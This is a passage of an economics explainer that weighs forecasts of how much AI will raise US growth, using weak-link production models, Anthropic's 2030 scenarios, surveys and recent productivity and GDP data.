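The formula follows from Jones and Tonetti's production function, which raises the amount of each task to the power (σ − 1)/σ, adds up the results, and raises the total to the power σ/(σ − 1). When σ is below one, (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task available in unlimited amounts contributes nothing to the sum. Only the share 1 − s is left, and raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives the factor above.

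Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's value of σ as 0.2. At that value, output rises by a factor of 0.5^(−0.25), or 1.19, if half of all tasks become free. This matches the 19% increase that Conversable Economist reports from Jones's article for a world where AI replaces all cognitive labour.

| Share of tasks that become free | Gain in output if σ = 0.2 | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 |
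|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 75% | 41% | 300% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |

Economists disagree about σ. Korinek, Jones and their colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one. Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail* gives Jones's figure for automating cognitive labour as roughly 50% over a decade, not 19%. The formula yields 50% if σ is 0.5 and cognitive labour makes up a third of all inputs.

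The 19% also assumes that the labour and equipment used in the remaining tasks stay fixed. If everyone who used to do the free tasks moved to the remaining ones with their equipment, output would rise by 138%. In practice some people would move and many would take years to do so. Weak links therefore keep gains small only if reorganisation is also slow. Slow reorganisation is the part of Cowen's case with the best historical support.

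Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation continues much as it has over the past 70 years, and find output per person 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. A 19% gain over 35 years averages half a point a year, so Jones and Cowen expect similar totals, but they differ about the timing. In the simulation, the boost averages 0.2 points a year in the first two decades and almost 0.7 in the next two. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in every scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, but this takes about 75 years.

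Growth can go that high because each weak link matters more when fewer are left. With σ at 0.2, output rises by 19% every time the remaining tasks halve. This adds half a percentage point to annual growth if each halving takes 35 years, and almost six points if it takes three. Automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. However, if people keep doing a small set of tasks forever, growth in the model eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

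According to Bayesian Investor, Jones puts the historical pace of automation at about 2% of the remaining tasks a year, enough to halve them every 35 years. Baseline growth already includes that pace, so AI would have to roughly double it to add Cowen's half point. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose AI will automate work far sooner than Jones imagines, and expects growth of at least 30%.

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones also presented a simulation, running to 2055, in which machines improve at every task as fast as computer chips have. Growth in that simulation reaches 4.7% and later 13%. If AI instead continues the historical pattern, growth rises gradually from 2% to 3%.

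All these simulations rest on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over, and they call this the weak link in their results. In what appears to be a later version of the paper, they lower their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers, from at least five percentage points a year to at least three. They still find a remarkably slow acceleration.

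### Four to five per cent

Moll and Imas are optimistic about the technology and, like Cowen, think the economy will hold it back. They ask how much richer people could plausibly be in 15 years and calculate the growth rate that would require. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

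They accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove labour as the limit on output. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Customers can afford the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
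- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Cowen doubts the first two as well, so the theory does not explain why his number is so much lower. At 2.5% growth, the economy would be 45% larger in 15 years, compared with 35% at 2%. Moll and Imas think a doubling is a reasonable baseline, although they say this is not a forecast. They appear to expect firms to automate far more work by about 2040 than Cowen does, but neither side derives its figure from a model.

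Moll has also bet money against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho win unless US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Because the rise is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. Moll and Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The result won't show whether Cowen or Moll is right, because Moll would win with growth at 2.5% or at 5%.

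### Anthropic's scenarios and Amodei's forecast

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for Anthropic's research institute. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which are meant to show what different assumptions about AI would imply by 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
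| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of use that replaces a worker's effort instead of assisting it | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Cowen's central forecast is close to the modest scenario, in which AI adds 0.4 points to growth. The scenarios differ partly because of adoption, as he would expect, but capability matters a great deal too. Suppose AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it no more widely than in the modest one. In the MIT Stone Center's simplified version of the model, TFP would be 4.8% higher after six years, a gain of about 0.8 points a year before any extra investment. So slow adoption alone does not keep the boost down to half a point. Cowen also has to assume that AI affects a limited range of tasks or saves little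 when people use it.

Much of the extra growth in the faster scenarios comes from investment. In the substantial scenario, TFP is only 3.1% higher in 2030, and most of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger. Physical bottlenecks of the kind Cowen mentions would therefore reduce growth considerably. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 43% above its path without AI if new capital is easy to supply, but 21% above it if capital is hard to supply.

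Faster research, by contrast, adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be, because physical tasks still slow research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists who read a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress.

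Amodei's forecast is in the range of the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas quote him as saying 10–15%, and Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) gives his projection as 10–20%. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a data center", which would automate most cognitive work and invent better chips, robots and medicines. Growth that fast requires the AIs to do most of their work without waiting for the people and institutions that Cowen thinks will slow them down.

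A model built by the research group Epoch AI goes higher still. With its default settings, it predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035, but Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect that.

### Surveys

Business leaders are more optimistic than Cowen. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used central bank surveys to question 6,000 executives, who expect AI to double productivity growth over the next three years, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. If productivity were growing by 1.5% a year, doubling would add 1.5 percentage points. The American public also seems to expect a lot from AI. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, though they did not ask respondents about growth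 itself.

Economists are less certain. The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked its panels, apparently in late 2025, whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the US and Western Europe over ten years. *AI and Growth* reports that 46% of the US panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The European results were almost the same. The question did not define "substantial", so someone who shares Cowen's forecast could have agreed or disagreed.

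Acemoglu was among those who disagreed, and said that applications capable of raising productivity substantially "aren't around yet". Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with the statement. He thought it more likely than not that AI would add half a point or more to productivity growth, so Cowen's estimate is at the low end of what Blanchard considers probable.

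## What productivity and GDP data show so far

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The annual rate is how much GDP would grow if it kept up that quarter's pace for a year. Output per hour at nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

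The table compares these figures with two earlier periods. The productivity averages come from *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper that University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026. The GDP averages use official annual growth rates, and the latest year's GDP growth is the mean of the four published quarterly rates.

| Period | GDP growth | Productivity growth, nonfarm business |
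|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004, yearly average | 3.4% | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2010–2019, yearly average | 2.4% | About 1.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | About 2.2% | 2.1% |

Over the whole year, productivity grew faster than in the 2010s, even though GDP did not. Total hours worked in the US are growing far more slowly than they did then, so output per hour accounts for more of GDP growth.

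A single strong quarter is almost no evidence about Cowen's forecast. An extra half point of annual growth adds about 0.12% to output in a quarter, or roughly $10 billion, and revisions are often much larger. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. It had put second-quarter growth at 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and now puts it at 2.2%. About a third of the latest revision came from lower estimates of inflation, not from extra spending. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software investment was revised up mainly because of new data on software prices.

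Some of the quarter's strength was also temporary. In the first estimate, the main change from the previous quarter was that firms were building up inventories (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) gives a running forecast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

The productivity figures will probably change too. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) covers the 5 November release, which preceded the GDP revision. If nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, accounted for the whole revision, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

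### Building AI and using it

Cowen's argument concerns what people gain by using AI, not what companies spend on building it, although that spending raises GDP straight away.

Investment figures overstate how much the building boom adds to growth, because the United States imports much of the equipment. GDP covers only domestic production, so when a company buys a $1 million server from Mexico, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract the same amount as an import.

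Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated how much imports of technology goods offset the contribution to growth from investment in computers, related equipment and software in the first three quarters of 2025. Subtracting these imports reduced the first-quarter contribution from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. J.P. Morgan had put the contribution of AI spending at 1.1 points.

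The net figures average a little under 0.4 points, but AI did not cause all of that, because firms were investing in computers and software long before the AI boom. However, Carpinelli and colleagues note that official statistics may miss some AI servers because these are recorded as everyday business costs instead of investment.

Imports again offset a large amount of growth in the third quarter of 2026. Niu (2026), in *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply up to 4.3%* (in Chinese), reports that investment in equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, while imports of all kinds took about 2.6 points off GDP growth. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, highlights a measure of private demand that rose by 5.8%. That measure leaves out trade, so it counts imported servers in full.

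The AI building boom could not add half a point to annual growth for decades, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If half of the equipment came from abroad, AI investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP every year to add half a point. After 20 years, annual AI investment would have increased by more than all US private investment today.

Completed data centres also sell services. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully used data centre pays for itself in about a year, so they expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

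How those sales affect GDP depends on the buyer. A household's chatbot subscription counts directly as consumption. A US car maker's subscription is a business cost, so it raises GDP only if the car maker produces more as a result.

### Whether AI explains faster productivity growth

The official productivity series leaves out general government and nonprofits, where Cowen expects AI to spread slowly. If those sectors gained nothing, adding half a point to GDP growth would require productivity growth at nonfarm businesses to rise by about 0.66 points. By Syverson's figures, it has risen by about that much, from 1.5% a year in the 2010s to 2.2% since mid-2022. If AI caused the whole increase, it is already adding the half point Cowen forecast.

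Generative AI is unlikely to have caused the acceleration in productivity, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the acceleration had begun. Syverson notes that AI investment was still small at that point. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Carollo and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence mostly in June 2026, conclude that the acceleration probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. In growth accounting for 2017 to 2024, software and software research account for half of the acceleration, and much of that software was in use before ChatGPT.

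The new rate is not unusual either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.2%, so the economy may simply have recovered from a weak decade.

AI could still have become one of the causes since then. To look for signs of this, Syverson compared the change in each industry's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of its firms using AI in 2025. Industries that used more AI had improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail had improved a lot while using little AI. Excluding it more than doubled the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern. Most of the 2019–2025 period also came before firms used much generative AI, so industries that were already improving quickly may just have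 been the first to adopt it.

Executives report little effect so far. Respondents to the survey by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues expect large gains over the next three years, but 91% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the past three. If the other 9% were of average size, each would have needed a gain of about 17% over that period to raise overall productivity by half a percentage point a year. The survey may miss small gains, though, because half a point a year comes to only 1.5% over three years, and few managers could distinguish that from the effects of other changes.

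Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argued the opposite in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that firms were starting to benefit from their AI investments. Official revisions had just lowered the job count while output held up, which implied more output per hour.

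Later figures weakened his case. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth at 2.2% for 2025, compared with 3.0% for 2024, when fewer firms used AI. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives a revised figure of 2.1% for 2025. The revision also lowered the estimate of fourth-quarter growth from an annual rate of 2.8% to 1.8%.

Brynjolfsson's argument relies on the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. When a company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, it is investing in future output, but national accounts record only the cost. If firms moved 1% of their working hours into such projects in one year, measured productivity would be about 1% lower than otherwise. Later, when the new methods raise output, measured growth overstates the true gain.

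This fits Cowen's view that reorganisation is the hard part of adopting AI. It also makes his forecast harder to refute, because weak productivity growth could mean that AI does little or that firms are still preparing to use it. The three economists found that the understatement could last well beyond a decade for earlier technologies.

In its February 2026 outlook, the CBO expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads. Lawder and Cowan report that it put the gain at only about 0.1 percentage points a year, a fifth of Cowen's estimate. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that the agency's 1.8% growth forecast already includes this gain. Without AI, the forecast would be about 1.7%, and adding Cowen's half point would bring growth to 2.2%, not 2.5%.

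### How long it would take to detect half a point

Suppose yearly productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of d percentage points. The average over n years then has a standard error of d/√n. By the usual rule, a gain stands out from chance when it is at least two standard errors. For a gain of half a point, that means

0.5 = 2d/√n, or n = (2d/0.5)²

If the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is 1.5 percentage points, it would take 36 years of data for a half-point rise in average growth to equal two standard errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth rates for 2021 to 2025 were 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2%. Their standard deviation is about 1.75 points, which raises the requirement to 49 years. But five years are a very small sample, and the result depends heavily on 2022. Without that year, the standard deviation falls below 0.5 points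 and the requirement falls to about three years. If the whole GDP gain came from nonfarm businesses, their productivity growth would rise by 0.66 points, and a standard deviation of 1.75 points would require about 28 years of data.

The formula also assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last and permanently changes the level of productivity, but some surprises reverse. Syverson thinks most of the rise and fall in measured productivity during the pandemic came from changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. If all surprises were temporary in this way, the error in the average would be proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and detection would take about seven years (2d/0.5).

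| Extra growth per year | Years to detect if surprises are permanent | Years to detect if they are temporary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 49 | 7 |
| 1 point | 12 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 points | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The table uses a d of 1.75 and is optimistic in other ways. It treats baseline growth as known. If economists had to estimate it from an equally long period before AI, the permanent-surprise figures would double. The table also assumes the boost arrives at full strength at once, whereas Cowen expects slow adoption. Even after the stated number of years, the test would detect a real gain of that size only about half the time.

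A bigger problem is that baseline growth changes. Average productivity growth roughly halved between 1995–2004 and the 2010s, then rose again before AI could have had much effect. Even a clear half-point increase would therefore not prove that AI caused it, and a flat average could hide a gain from AI. To isolate AI's effect, economists need evidence from firms and industries that adopted it at different times. National averages can quickly show a boost of several points, but they probably will not show within a decade whether Cowen's forecast or the CBO's is more accurate.

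### Gains missing from the statistics

Cowen argues that some of AI's benefits will never appear in growth figures, partly because workers will keep the time they save. This is plausible for salaried staff, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts mainly from the hours employers pay for. An employee who finishes early without telling their employer is still counted as working.

Hidden leisure could conceal half a point of annual productivity growth if workers idled for an extra 0.5% of their paid time each year. In a 40-hour week, that would be about two hours after ten years and nearly six after 30. Many office workers could hide two hours from their employers, but six would be harder because competitors could offer the same service with fewer staff and charge less. Hidden leisure could therefore conceal the whole effect for a decade, but probably not for as long as Cowen expects the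 boost to last.

It might also explain part of Bloom's result, since executives cannot report a gain that their employees keep to themselves. But the survey would have found the same thing if AI had saved no time, so it is not evidence for Cowen's claim.

His argument about new goods is stronger. GDP records what people pay for a medicine, which may be far less than it is worth to them. About 50,000 Americans die of pancreatic cancer each year. If saving each of them were worth $5 million, a complete cure would be worth $250 billion a year, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. But if 65,000 patients each paid $200,000 for the cure, it would add $13 billion to GDP, or 0.04%, and less if it replaced older treatments.

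Cowen expects that over about 40 years, AI will help cure nearly everything that now kills people. About three million Americans die each year, so valuing each life at $5 million, preventing those deaths would be worth nearly half of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about one percentage point a year, twice the boost he forecasts. The calculation is crude, because people who survive one disease later die of something else, but it shows that the benefit missing from GDP could easily be larger than the benefit GDP records.

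Statisticians also missed much of the value of earlier inventions such as antibiotics. Cowen's 2% baseline leaves out those gains, so a fair comparison has to leave out the equivalent gains from AI. Unmeasured benefits can explain growth below his forecast only if they make up a larger share of progress than they used to.

GDP and productivity data can test Cowen's half-point estimate only if it is a forecast of measured growth, because they don't count free time or the full value of cures. Such a forecast could be wrong even if AI is as useful as Cowen expects, and it becomes less likely to come true as people take more of the benefit as leisure or longer lives.
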